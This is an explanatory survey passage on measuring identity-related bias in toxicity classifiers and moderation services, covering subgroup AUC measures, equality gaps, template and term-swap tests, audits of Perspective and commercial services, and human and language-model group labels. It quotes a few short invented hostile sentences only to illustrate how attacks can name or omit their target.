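The same team proposed three separate measures in its place. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, call toxic comments positive and non-toxic ones negative, which explains the abbreviations:

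- Subgroup AUC compares the subgroup's toxic comments with its non-toxic ones.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with non-toxic subgroup comments.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic background comments with toxic subgroup comments.

Each comparison in the example involves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Within the subgroup, the toxic comment that scores 0.65 falls below the harmless one that scores 0.7. The other 15 pairs are in the right order, so the subgroup AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A low subgroup AUC means the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments poorly within the group.

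For BPSN AUC, the toxic background comment that scores 0.5 ranks below two harmless subgroup comments, which score 0.6 and 0.7. The other 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.88. Any threshold low enough to catch that toxic comment will also flag the two harmless ones. A low BPSN AUC is therefore a sign of false positives in the subgroup, the same problem seen with "I am a gay man".

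The BNSP AUC is 16/16 because every toxic subgroup comment scores at least 0.65 and no harmless background comment scores above 0.3. A low value would mean that toxic comments in the subgroup score below harmless comments elsewhere, which would suggest false negatives.

These 16 comments also show the problem with pinned AUC, which is that it changes with the proportion of toxic comments in the subgroup. Mixing the eight subgroup comments with the eight background ones gives a pinned AUC of 61/64, or 0.953, the average of the three values above and the background's own AUC of 16/16. Suppose the subgroup had twice as many toxic comments as harmless ones, with the same spread of scores, while the background stayed evenly split. Pairs involving harmless subgroup comments would make up less of the total, and pinned AUC would rise to 0.964. Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC would stay the same, because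 they don't depend on the proportion of toxic comments.

Researchers often average each measure over all the terms, as in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022). An average is convenient for comparing classifiers but can hide a serious fault. For the first version of Perspective, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, yet the average over the 20 worst-performing terms was above 0.9. An auditor should report the lowest values along with the average.

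### Average equality gap

A classifier can score one group's comments higher without putting any toxic and harmless comments in the wrong order. The AUC measures then show nothing wrong, although an operator who sets a strict threshold may still flag more of that group's harmless comments. Borkan and colleagues designed the average equality gap, or AEG, to detect such shifts. It compares like with like:

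AEG = ½ − P(a random background comment scores higher than a random subgroup comment)

The positive AEG uses only toxic comments and the negative AEG only non-toxic ones. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5. A value above zero means the subgroup's comments tend to score higher than the background's, and a value below zero means they tend to score lower.

In the example, a harmless background comment outscores a harmless subgroup comment in one of 16 pairs, and two pairs are tied. Each tie counts as half, so the probability is 2/16 and the negative AEG is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, a strong upward shift. Among toxic comments the count is 6.5 out of 16, which gives a positive AEG of 0.09. The classifier scores toxic comments in the two sets similarly but gives harmless subgroup comments much higher scores than harmless background comments.

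| Measure | Comments compared | Result in the example | Fault it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and non-toxic, both in the subgroup | 0.94 | Poor separation within the subgroup |
| BPSN AUC | Toxic background, non-toxic subgroup | 0.88 | Harmless subgroup comments score too high |
| BNSP AUC | Non-toxic background, toxic subgroup | 1.00 | Toxic subgroup comments score too low |
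| Negative AEG | Non-toxic in both sets | 0.375 | Scores for harmless comments shift up or down |
| Positive AEG | Toxic in both sets | 0.09 | Scores for toxic comments shift up or down |

Borkan and colleagues tested the measures on simulated scores. When a subgroup's scores were slightly too high, the AUCs stayed at 0.99 or above but both AEGs reached 0.42. None of the five measures showed a problem when the subgroup's scores were more spread out than the background's but had a similar average, and the scores of toxic and harmless comments did not overlap. They caution that a high AEG may not matter in practice if a single threshold still works for every group. A low AUC is more serious because no threshold can then separate toxic from harmless comments perfectly.

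### Template sentences

Auditors can use a list of identity terms to generate the comments on which they calculate these measures, as well as to sort comments into groups. Dixon and colleagues inserted each term into their templates, producing 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. The template "___ people are gross and universally terrible" produces a toxic comment with any of the terms, while "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" produces a harmless one.

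Templates avoid two problems with real comments. The labels are hardly in doubt, and every identity term appears in the same sentences, so no group has more borderline cases. If the harmless sentences score higher with "gay" than with "canadian", the word itself must be causing the difference.

However, the template sentences are short and artificial. In the version used in the first edition of *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues, 2024), they averaged five words, and some were as short as "hug gay". A classifier may do well on such phrases and badly on a long argument about same-sex marriage. Because every sentence is made by filling a blank with a listed term, a low false negative rate on the templates shows only that the classifier catches crude attacks containing those terms.

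### Swapping one term for another

Another kind of test replaces one identity term in a sentence with another and checks whether the score changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* and used the term counterfactual token fairness for scores that stay the same. Their classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. In the same sentence, "Muslim" scored 0.46, "Jewish" 0.28 and "Christian" 0.04.

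For a comment x, let Φ(x) be the set of versions produced by swapping its identity term for each of the others, and let f be the classifier's score. The gap for that comment is the average difference between the original score and the scores of its versions:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

The gap for a test set is the average over its comments that have at least one swapped version. If a comment contains no listed term, Φ(x) is empty and the comment is left out of the average. An attack on Muslims that contains no listed term therefore has no effect on the result, however the classifier scores it.

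Unlike the group measures, swapping does not require toxicity labels, since it compares a sentence only with its own variants. But it assumes that the variants deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a pair that deserves different scores, because people use the first as an insult. They expected such pairs to be more common among toxic comments, where a stereotype may insult one group and make no sense for another. They therefore concentrated on harmless comments, and used only those of ten words or fewer because a swap is more likely to make sense in a short comment. On harmless comments from an internet forum, the average gap in scores was 0.14.

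A classifier can have a small gap and still give wrong scores. One tested remedy, called blindness, replaced every listed term with the same marker before the classifier read the comment. This reduced the gap for those terms to zero by design. But "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" now both scored 0.61, so the classifier had become consistent by giving the harmless sentence about straight people a high score too. For identity terms left off the list, the gap barely changed, from 0.091 to 0.090.

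A different remedy penalised the classifier during training whenever a swap changed its score. At its strongest, this halved the average gap between identity terms in the share of harmless comments correctly passed, from 0.084 to 0.041. But the gap in the share of toxic comments correctly caught grew from 0.082 to 0.112. Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught and the new one missed. They judged that 27 had asymmetric pairs, meaning that the identity term helped make the comment toxic. An auditor who reported only the swap test would have recorded a large improvement and missed these failures on toxic comments.

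### Two versions of Perspective

In the best-documented use of these measures, Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier with the sixth. Jigsaw had trained the sixth version with extra harmless text containing the terms most associated with toxicity. The results below come from the template sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
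|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than chance and means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group. The sixth version scored the toxic sentence higher in most of these pairs. The negative AEG fell much less, so harmless sentences with these words still scored higher than other harmless sentences, but rarely higher than toxic ones. BNSP AUC was at least 0.94 for every term in both versions, which is unsurprising when the toxic sentences are as blunt as "I hate all ___".

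Borkan and colleagues then repeated the comparison on Civil Comments, where human raters rather than a word list had labeled the groups mentioned in 450,000 comments. The AUCs were lower than on the templates and varied more from group to group. The results thus showed more bias on real comments, although the groups with the worst scores were much the same. Some of the difference may come from labeling errors or comments that are hard for anyone to judge.

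The improvement was also narrower than the templates suggested. The sixth version did better for most groups on comments of under 100 characters, but its performance on all comments together had hardly changed. Most of the training text Jigsaw added was short, because the association between identity terms and toxicity was strongest in short comments. Scores did not improve for comments about Black or Asian people, for whose terms Jigsaw had added no text.

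### Perspective's last year

Perspective still operates but will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits in February 2026, so auditors who do not already have access can no longer get it.

Existing results are also hard to compare. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers or a record of changes. When other researchers rescored a collection of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. A difference between two audits may therefore reflect retraining rather than the groups or terms the auditors chose.

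Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its documentation. If a comment's only identity term came after that point, a word search would put the comment in the subgroup even though the term could not have affected the score.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* comes with Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After Perspective closes, auditors can use these scores to recalculate any of the AUC measures with a better list of identity terms or with human labels, since that only changes which scores go in which set. They can't use them to run new swap tests, which need scores for sentences that Perspective hasn't scored.

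### Audits of current moderation services

In a 2025 comparison of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues applied most of these methods to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They queried all of these services between March and August 2024. They measured differences between groups with pinned AUC, although its inventors had advised six years earlier against using it on unbalanced data. They avoided this problem by including equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments for each group.

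On Civil Comments, Perspective's pinned AUC ranged from 0.86 for comments about LGBTQIA+ people to 0.98 for comments about Latinx people. OpenAI's ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 and was also lowest for comments about LGBTQIA+ people. Google's fell to 0.45 for comments about disabled people, which is worse than chance. In a separate set of 400 machine-generated statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

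Hartmann and colleagues also ran a swap test with 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one. "Gay" had one of the clearest effects, raising the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Terms for Latinx people mostly scored lower than their White counterparts. The test produced no reliable result for disability. They attribute this partly to a lack of disability terms in the templates by Dixon and colleagues, but those templates do include "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed".

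Other auditors deliberately measure only wrongful flagging. In the revised edition of *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, prepared for a November 2025 conference, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested five services on comments, tweets, and summaries of films and television episodes. They define speech suppression for a group as the false positive rate on text related to that group divided by the false positive rate on the whole dataset. A value of 2 means the service flags harmless text related to the group twice as often as harmless text in general.

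The ratio allows comparisons between strict and lenient services, but it doesn't show how common the errors are. A rise from 1% to 2% gives the same value as a rise from 40% to 80%. The first edition, by Anigboro and colleagues, gives overall false positive rates of 19% for OpenAI's service, 20% for Llama Guard (a moderation model from Meta) and 30% for an Anthropic model they had instructed to moderate. On comments and tweets, OpenAI's flags had their worst ratio, 2.19, on text about non-Christian religions, and Llama Guard had its worst, 2.33, on text about white people. Both editions found more suppression for text about seven of the nine groups than for other text. The exceptions were Christians and straight people.

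The type of wrongful flag also varied by group. Proebsting and colleagues found that services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. A single toxicity score would not have shown these differences.

The groups in some of the datasets came from word lists, which Anigboro and colleagues checked against human labels for 445,293 comments. They describe the accuracy as high for every group except men. But plain accuracy is as poor a measure here as it is for rare toxic comments. Assigning no comments to the non-white group would have been 95% accurate, compared with 94% for the word list. For disability, the figures were 98.8% and 98%. The lists left out ambiguous words such as "black", which may explain why they were no more accurate than using no list.

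### Measuring language models

Large language models complicate the choice of measure because many return a verdict without a usable score. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested 13 models on the same items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. For most models, Hu could read the probability the model gave to "flag" rather than "do not flag", which can be used to calculate an AUC. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini does not provide those probabilities. An auditor of such a model can compare error rates or ask it to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, but many comments will then get the same rating.

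The models made different kinds of error. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Llama was one of two models that flagged a harmless statement in which someone disclosed something about themselves. OLMo let through a statement that excluded a group without using a slur. Both are small open models about two years old, but newer models also make one kind of error more often than the other. For example, gpt-5.4-mini flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones. Hu reports these rates by benchmark rather than by group, so they show whether a model is strict or lenient overall but not which groups its errors affect.

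Every post in Chance and Chang's audit contained a partly reclaimed slur, so they could compare friendly and hostile uses of the same word, which is not possible when comparing a subgroup with the background. Some of the systems they tested only report whether a text is unsafe, and they counted an "unsafe" result as classifying the slur as derogatory. A system that flagged a friendly post for its sexual content would therefore appear to have misclassified the slur.

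### Why a word list suits wrongful flagging

The case for using identity terms depends on what causes the false positives. If the word "gay" itself raises a comment's score, the harmless comments at risk are those containing it, and a word search will find them all. The audit then loses little by leaving out harmless comments about gay people that use no such word. Selecting comments by human labels instead could make the bias harder to see, because it would mix comments that contain the word with comments that don't.

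There is good evidence that words do have this effect. In the swap tests, changing only the term moved a sentence's score from 0.02 to 0.98. Adding harmless text that contained particular terms improved Perspective's results for those terms and left others largely unchanged. Hartmann and colleagues also used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a score by hiding words and observing the change. Of the 50 word groups that contributed most to false positives by Google's service, 26 were identity terms.

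They then took a random sample of 928 false positives from all five services and sorted them by likely cause. Neutral sentences flagged mainly because of an identity term accounted for 27% of the causes recorded for Microsoft's service, 20% for Amazon's and 6% for Perspective. Other false positives included descriptions of discrimination, replies to hateful posts, slurs used without hostility and comments written in dialect. Some of these also contain identity terms, but the term alone does not explain the error. They also found triggers that few lists would include, such as "israeli", "mohammed" and "mentally".

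Google's results for Muslims show how a swap test can miss words that trigger false positives. The service wrongly flagged a great many harmless comments about Muslims, yet swapping the identity terms barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam", or paraphrases, may have caused the errors. An auditor who finds a high false positive rate but a small swap gap should therefore look for other words that the wrongly flagged comments share and add them to the test.

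The argument from triggers applies only to false positives, where an identity term can cause a classifier to wrongly flag a comment. But a classifier may miss an attack because the attack contains no identity term.

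## Replacing word lists with labels from people or models

The main alternative to a word list is to have someone read each comment and record which groups it concerns. A reader can tell that "people who do not believe in any god" means atheists and that "black" in "black coffee" does not refer to race. But readers label only the comments they receive, answer only the question on the form, and often disagree. An attack that contains no identity term can be missed for any of these reasons.

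### The Civil Comments identity labels

The most widely used labels of this kind are in the Civil Comments dataset. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers rate all 1.8 million comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". For about 450,000 comments, workers also chose from a fixed list to answer questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?"

The list covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. Under religion, for example, workers could choose Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist or "other religion". The list left out age and nationality, so a worker who read an attack on Somalis could at best mark it as about Black people or another ethnicity. Borkan and colleagues kept the list short so that workers would answer accurately and every identity would have enough comments to analyse. Even so, some groups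 are small, such as transgender people, with only 2,499 comments marked as referring to them, about 530 of them toxic.

Three-quarters of the collection has no identity labels. A blank means that nobody answered the questions, but an auditor can easily misread it as "no group" and put unlabelled attacks on Muslims into the background, as a word list would.

The 450,000 comments were also not a random sample. Borkan and colleagues chose some of them with models trained on earlier rounds of identity labelling, so that workers would see comments about groups more often. This saved money, because most randomly chosen comments would not have been about any group. But such a model is best at recognising comments similar to those already labelled, so an attack that uses a new slur, or doesn't name the group, is less likely to reach a worker. Borkan and colleagues do not say how many comments they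 chose this way, so an auditor cannot correct for the effect.

Goyal and colleagues used the same labels to compare rater pools. They combined the labels with models that detect mentions of identity to find comments that mentioned Black or LGBTQ people. They excluded comments with labels for those groups from their neutral set. If they drew that set from the whole collection, some of its comments may mention the groups but lack the labels.

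Users of the labels must also decide how many workers have to agree, and many require about half. *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs* (Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani, 2022) cites a comment complaining that "the gay brings out the worst in some 'TradCaths'", meaning traditionalist Catholics. Four of ten workers marked it as referring to homosexuality, so a 50% cut-off excludes it from the group, although a simple search for "gay" would have found it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accepted labels with at least 50% agreement, while Klu and Sethi required more than 50%, so a comment that split ten workers evenly would count in the first study but not in the second.

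A cut-off removes comments that only some readers think refer to a group. These probably include many coded attacks, since fewer people will recognise the code. A lower cut-off would keep more of these comments, but also more mistaken labels.

Borkan and colleagues did not measure how much their labels improve on substring matching and left that to later work. Klu and Sethi came closest to measuring it when they tested matching rules against the labels. Substring matching missed only 10 comments that workers had labelled for race, nationality or ethnicity and 34 for sexual orientation or gender, but 1,572 for religion. These counts may leave out comments with no listed term, so the true numbers may be higher. Anigboro and colleagues also checked their word lists against human labels. Neither comparison shows how a classifier's false negative rate for a group changes when an auditor switches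 from a list to labels.

### Mentioning a group and attacking it

Civil Comments workers recorded which groups a comment referred to, but a toxic comment can refer to one group while attacking another. For example, a careful worker would mark both Christians and gay people for the invented comment "Christians who hate gay people are vermin", although it attacks only Christians.

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) gives an example from a collection of Persian tweets. The tweet mourns Mahsa Amini, whose case became a focus of protest in Iran in 2022. Its author calls the people responsible "bastards" and asks what they did to "this girl". The targets are Iranian state officials, but a model trained to identify targets labelled the target as "gender".

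Even within a single paper, researchers can confuse toxicity in comments that mention a group with toxicity directed at that group. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, developed a method for comparing how common a condition is in different groups when many cases go unrecorded, and also tried it on toxic comments. Their methods section warns that an identity label in Civil Comments does not mean the toxicity is directed at that identity. Yet their introduction describes toxic speech as disproportionately "directed towards Muslim, transgender, or Black users". They actually estimated how often comments that refer to these groups are toxic. The labels also contain no information about the users who wrote or read the comments.

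The right label depends on which error the auditor wants to measure. Harmless comments attack nobody, so auditors have to calculate a false positive rate for gay people from harmless comments that mention them. To measure how well a classifier protects gay people, they need the false negative rate on toxic comments that attack them. One set of labels can serve both purposes only if the labellers recorded mentions and targets separately.

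### Datasets that record the target

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) collected labels for 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and websites known for hate. Three crowd workers judged each post. Only workers who thought it could offend someone were asked whether it involved a group. They then picked the group from a list or typed their own, and wrote down the stereotypes the post implied. For example, the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified.

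Letting workers name groups in their own words avoids the limits of a fixed list. They named 1,414 different groups, though an auditor would have to merge different names for the same people. However, the instructions asked for the group "referenced or targeted", so the labels do not separate mentions from attacks. Posts that every worker considered harmless also have no group label, so an auditor cannot use the data to calculate a false positive rate for each group.

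HateXplain, a 2021 dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, has labels for the groups targeted and marks the words that led labellers to their decision. An auditor can check whether those words include a name for the group. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus also records target identities, but its labellers answered several questions about each comment instead of giving a single verdict on hate. A statistical model combines the answers into a score and adjusts for some labellers being stricter than others.

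In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) merged HateXplain with four other datasets to produce nearly 300,000 texts. Six trained students gave 11,498 of them one of 24 target labels, including "no target". They labelled harmless texts as well as toxic ones, so auditors can use this part of the dataset to measure both error rates. For harmless texts, however, "target" can only mean the group the text is about. Of the texts with no target, 38% were toxic, which confirms that many toxic comments attack no group.

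Each TRuST text has only one label, so an attack on Black women must count as an attack on either Black people or women. The test set is also too small for many comparisons. Of its 982 texts, only eight are about Chinese people and nine about Mexicans.

In ParsHate, three native speakers labelled each of 10,000 tweets and recorded the category of people attacked and whether the tweet named its target. The second label lets researchers measure separately how well a system handles tweets that don't name their target. However, about three-quarters of the hateful tweets attack political targets, and few attack ethnic groups or women.

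| Dataset | Texts with human group labels | What labellers recorded | Do harmless texts have a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | About 450,000 | Groups the comment refers to | Yes |
| Social Bias Frames | 44,671 | Groups referred to or targeted | Only if a worker thought the post might offend |
| TRuST | 11,498 | One target | Yes |
| ParsHate | 10,000 | Categories attacked, and whether the tweet names the target | No |

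### How far labellers agree

Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that allows for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. If people agree on a share Pₒ of the items and would agree on a share Pₑ by chance, kappa is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle. Workers on Social Bias Frames named exactly the same group 80.2% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.50, which implies that they would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance. The trained students who labelled TRuST agreed more, with an alpha of 0.66 for the target group. Their alpha for whether the text was toxic was lower, at 0.56.

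Untrained labellers did much worse when Klu and Sethi asked them to find identity terms themselves. At least five people read each of 337 Civil Comments, marked the words connected with an identity and assigned each to a category. Their agreement was about 0.40 on a statistic similar to kappa. When software highlighted the terms that matched its lexicon, agreement rose to 0.76 and the typical time per judgment fell from 82.5 seconds to 45.5.

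The low figure is partly due to the task, because Klu and Sethi had chosen comments on which their matching rules gave different results, and marking words is harder than ticking a group. The higher figure also overstates how well the labellers would agree independently, since people who see the same suggestions will tend to accept the same ones. Such suggestions are risky for an auditor trying to stop relying on a word list, because they draw labellers' attention back to the words on the list.

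Labellers still disagree when they see more context. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, showed labellers whole threads from banned Reddit forums and asked whether each comment targeted anyone. The three experts, who were the researchers themselves, reached an average kappa of 0.58, and the crowd workers reached 0.36. When the experts agreed that a comment had a target, their kappa was 0.73 for whether it concerned race, but only 0.11 for "other target category". That category included targets the researchers had not planned for, such as body size or poverty. An "other" option may therefore do little to make up for groups missing from a list.

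Labelling instructions can also increase the number of comments counted as targeting a group. Barbarestani and colleagues gave "moron" as an example of a word that targets people with disabilities. If labellers follow that example, they will label many ordinary insults to individuals as attacks on disabled people. A classifier that catches these insults will then appear to protect disabled people well, even if it misses attacks on them that contain no insults.

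### Mentions that labellers missed

Reyero Lobo and colleagues tried to measure how often the Civil Comments workers had overlooked a mention of a group. They searched 18,948 comments that workers had not labelled for gender or sexual orientation, using an ontology (a structured vocabulary that links related concepts) with 14,280 entries on gender, sex and sexual orientation. They concluded that 575 of the comments (571 in their results section), or 3%, mentioned these groups.

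Some of the misses look like real mistakes. None of the ten workers who read a comment calling gender dysphoria a mental disorder connected it with LGBT people, although the term describes distress that many transgender people experience. They marked the comment as about mental illness. Four workers missed the homophobic slur in "Nazi pansies".

Other hits are doubtful. The first version of the search matched "Most liberals are white hon" because "hon" can be a transphobic slur, but here it is almost certainly short for "honey". It also matched a remark that the "Congressional Liberal Black Caucus is unfit to serve", solely because of the word "serve". Reyero Lobo and colleagues acknowledged the problem with "serve" and used a stricter version to get the count of 571. That version gave priority to concepts directly related to gender and sexual orientation. But their example from the stricter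 search is a comment about abortion that matched on "control" and "selection", among other words. They do not report checking all the hits by hand.

The 3% is therefore not a reliable estimate of labellers' errors. It also isn't a rate for Civil Comments as a whole, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of comments about each type of identity. Although the ontology is far larger than most identity-term lists, the method still searches for words. It can find a name or slur that labellers failed to recognise, but both the labellers and the search would miss an attack without any such word.

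Labellers may catch more references to groups if the question explicitly includes implicit ones. For *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,954 recordings in English and Spanish. They asked whether each one referred to a group "either explicitly or implicitly" and allowed free answers. Three people labelled each recording, reviewed the majority verdict individually and then discussed the disputed cases. If they still disagreed, they recorded "No consensus".

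The researchers did this work themselves to handle ambiguous cases better than crowd workers would. The first round took each of them 30 to 45 seconds per recording. At that speed, one person would need 3,750 to 5,625 hours to read the 450,000 Civil Comments that have identity labels, not counting review or discussion.

### Labels from language models

A large language model can read that many comments at far lower cost, and researchers already use such models to assign group labels. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) prompts a model to judge whether a comment from Civil Comments is toxic and to identify which religions it mentions "in any way". *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to fill in target groups missing from a dataset of implicit hate, after showing it eight examples. The first paper's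 labels cover groups mentioned and the second's cover groups targeted, so they are no more interchangeable than human labels of the two kinds.

Agreement between models and people varies greatly from study to study. Barbarestani and colleagues measured agreement with their experts on whether a comment targeted anyone, and found a kappa of 0.40 for a version of GPT-3, now several generations old, and 0.58 for the majority vote of crowd workers. On the 24 labels in TRuST, GPT-4o matched the human label for 75% of texts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 74%. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, reached 76% after training on the dataset. GPT-4o sometimes confused attacks on ethnic groups with texts that had no target. These scores may be inflated, because GPT-3 wrote 40% of the test texts and accuracy was 20% higher on those than on texts by people.

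Atil and colleagues then used BERT to label the roughly 287,000 TRuST texts that nobody had labelled by hand. If its accuracy was similar on those texts, about a quarter of its target labels are wrong, so an auditor should use only the human-labelled part.

Newer models can agree closely with people about the target of a post when both consider it toxic. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines hostile posts about artificial intelligence, whose targets are not demographic groups. When people and a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family both considered a post toxic, they agreed on its target 95.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94. In a separate test on every post that people had marked as toxic, whether or not the model agreed, kappa was only 0.62 for GPT-5-mini and 0.41 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5-mini scored higher mainly because it labelled more posts toxic and so gave more of them a target.

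A model that fails to detect an attack in a comment is unlikely to label the comment's target. If the classifier under audit is a similar model, it may miss the same comment, and the audit will then leave out a false negative it is meant to count. Asking for the target of every comment, without first asking whether the comment is toxic, would avoid this particular problem.

ParsHate offers the most direct evidence on whether models can identify targets that a text doesn't name. Bokaei and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on the data. Tweets that didn't name their target made up 35% of the hateful tweets but about 58% of the model's target errors. If the test tweets had the same mix, the model was about 2.6 times as likely to get the target wrong when the tweet didn't name it (0.58/0.35 divided by 0.42/0.65). It often predicted "politics", the most common category in its training data.

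Bokaei and colleagues tested GPT-5 without training it on the tweets, and it made the opposite mistake, assigning too many groups. It found 80% of the attacks based on gender, but only 22% of the tweets it put in that category belonged there. For nationality, it found 61% of the attacks, but only 7% of the tweets it marked were correct. An auditor who relied on those labels would calculate a false negative rate for attacks on nationalities from tweets that mostly attacked someone else. Bokaei and colleagues do not break down GPT-5's target errors by whether the tweet named its target. Most of the targets were political, so the results could differ for demographic groups.

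A language model that also supplies the toxicity labels can add another bias. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares how readily models label comments as hateful when they target 14 different identities, after adjusting for how strict each model is overall. The models' thresholds varied with the target, and for some identities every model applied the hateful label more readily than expected. If a model applies it less readily for one group, it will more often label subtle attacks on that group as non-toxic. The false negative rate will then exclude those attacks, and the audit will overstate how well the classifier protects that group.

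An auditor can test a model before trusting its group labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) includes a suitable task, in which the model identifies which of 26 demographic and political groups an implicitly hateful tweet attacks. The correct answers are labels by trained research assistants. Implicitly hateful tweets can still name the group they attack, so the auditor would need to separately score the tweets that don't.

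## How a comment can attack a group without naming it

Studies of subtle abuse often merge two questions: whether a comment names the group it attacks, and whether its hostility is open. Open hostility uses slurs, profanity or plain abuse, and implicit hostility does without them. The answers combine in four ways. These invented comments could all appear under a news story about a racing team's first all-female crew of engineers:

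| | Open hostility | Implicit hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Group named | "Women are idiots." | "I've never met a woman who can read a map." |
| Group not named | "They're all idiots." | "So who's making dinner?" |

A search for "woman" and "women" finds the comments in the top row and misses those in the bottom row, even when the hostility is open. A classifier that relies heavily on insults may do well on the left-hand column and badly on the right. The search and the classifier can therefore miss different comments, and only "So who's making dinner?" is likely to be missed by both.

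A list misses two kinds of attacks. An unlisted mention names the group with a word that isn't on the list, such as a slur or a misspelling. An unnamed attack, like either comment in the bottom row, contains no word for the group.

### What "implicit hate" datasets contain

The phrase "implicit hate" usually describes how a comment expresses hostility, and many implicitly hateful comments name their target. In *Implicitly Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) define implicit abuse as abuse expressed without a clearly abusive word such as "scum". Most of their examples of abuse against groups name the group, as in "Liberals are not very smart". In a later paper, *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, the same three linguists had classifiers distinguish "Muslims contaminate our planet", which is implicit abuse,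 from "Muslims despise terrorism", which isn't. A list of identity terms that includes "muslims" would match both sentences.

Other researchers use "implicit hate speech" for both properties at once. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, describe it as using "codified messages without identity terms". Results for implicit hate are usually not results for attacks that leave the group unnamed, even though this description suggests they are. Two widely used datasets show why.

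In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen et al. (2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them meant to be toxic. They report that 98.2% of the statements are implicit, meaning only that they contain no words from a list of profanity and slurs. They wanted the groups to appear "by name", so they showed GPT-3 example sentences that mentioned a group and asked for more like them. In a sample checked by people, 81% to 84% of the statements referred to the intended group, depending on how the text was generated.

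Some of the remaining 16% to 19% are harmless, and some mention a different group from the one intended, so they are not all unnamed attacks. Some statements in the 81% to 84% also don't name their group, because the labellers could count indirect references, such as a woman's remark about wearing a headscarf. ToxiGen does include unnamed attacks, such as one that begins "They have been bred to be good at sports". But the published figures don't show how many, and the dataset mostly tests implicit hostility towards named groups.

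To build the Implicit Hate Corpus, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021, *Latent Hatred*) collected 4.7 million tweets posted between 2015 and 2017 by the accounts of American hate groups. They kept tweets containing at least one of the 25 words most typical of each group's ideology, then removed those that an existing classifier judged offensive or that contained a listed swearword or slur. Labellers sorted the rest into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate. After adding tweets and posts from other sources to fill out the rarer types, the researchers had 6,346 examples of implicit hate. They sorted these into white grievance, incitement to violence, claims of inferiority, irony, threats, and stereotypes and misinformation, with a small remainder. These categories don't record whether a tweet names its target.

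The paper gives six sample tweets, one for each category. Two name the group they attack ("black people" and "muslims"), one mentions Mexico but not Mexicans, and three name only white people, as in "white revolution is the only solution". Six tweets are far too few to estimate proportions, but ElSherief and colleagues also mention a "high density of identity terms like Jew and Black" in the hateful tweets, which they blame for false positives in their own classifier.

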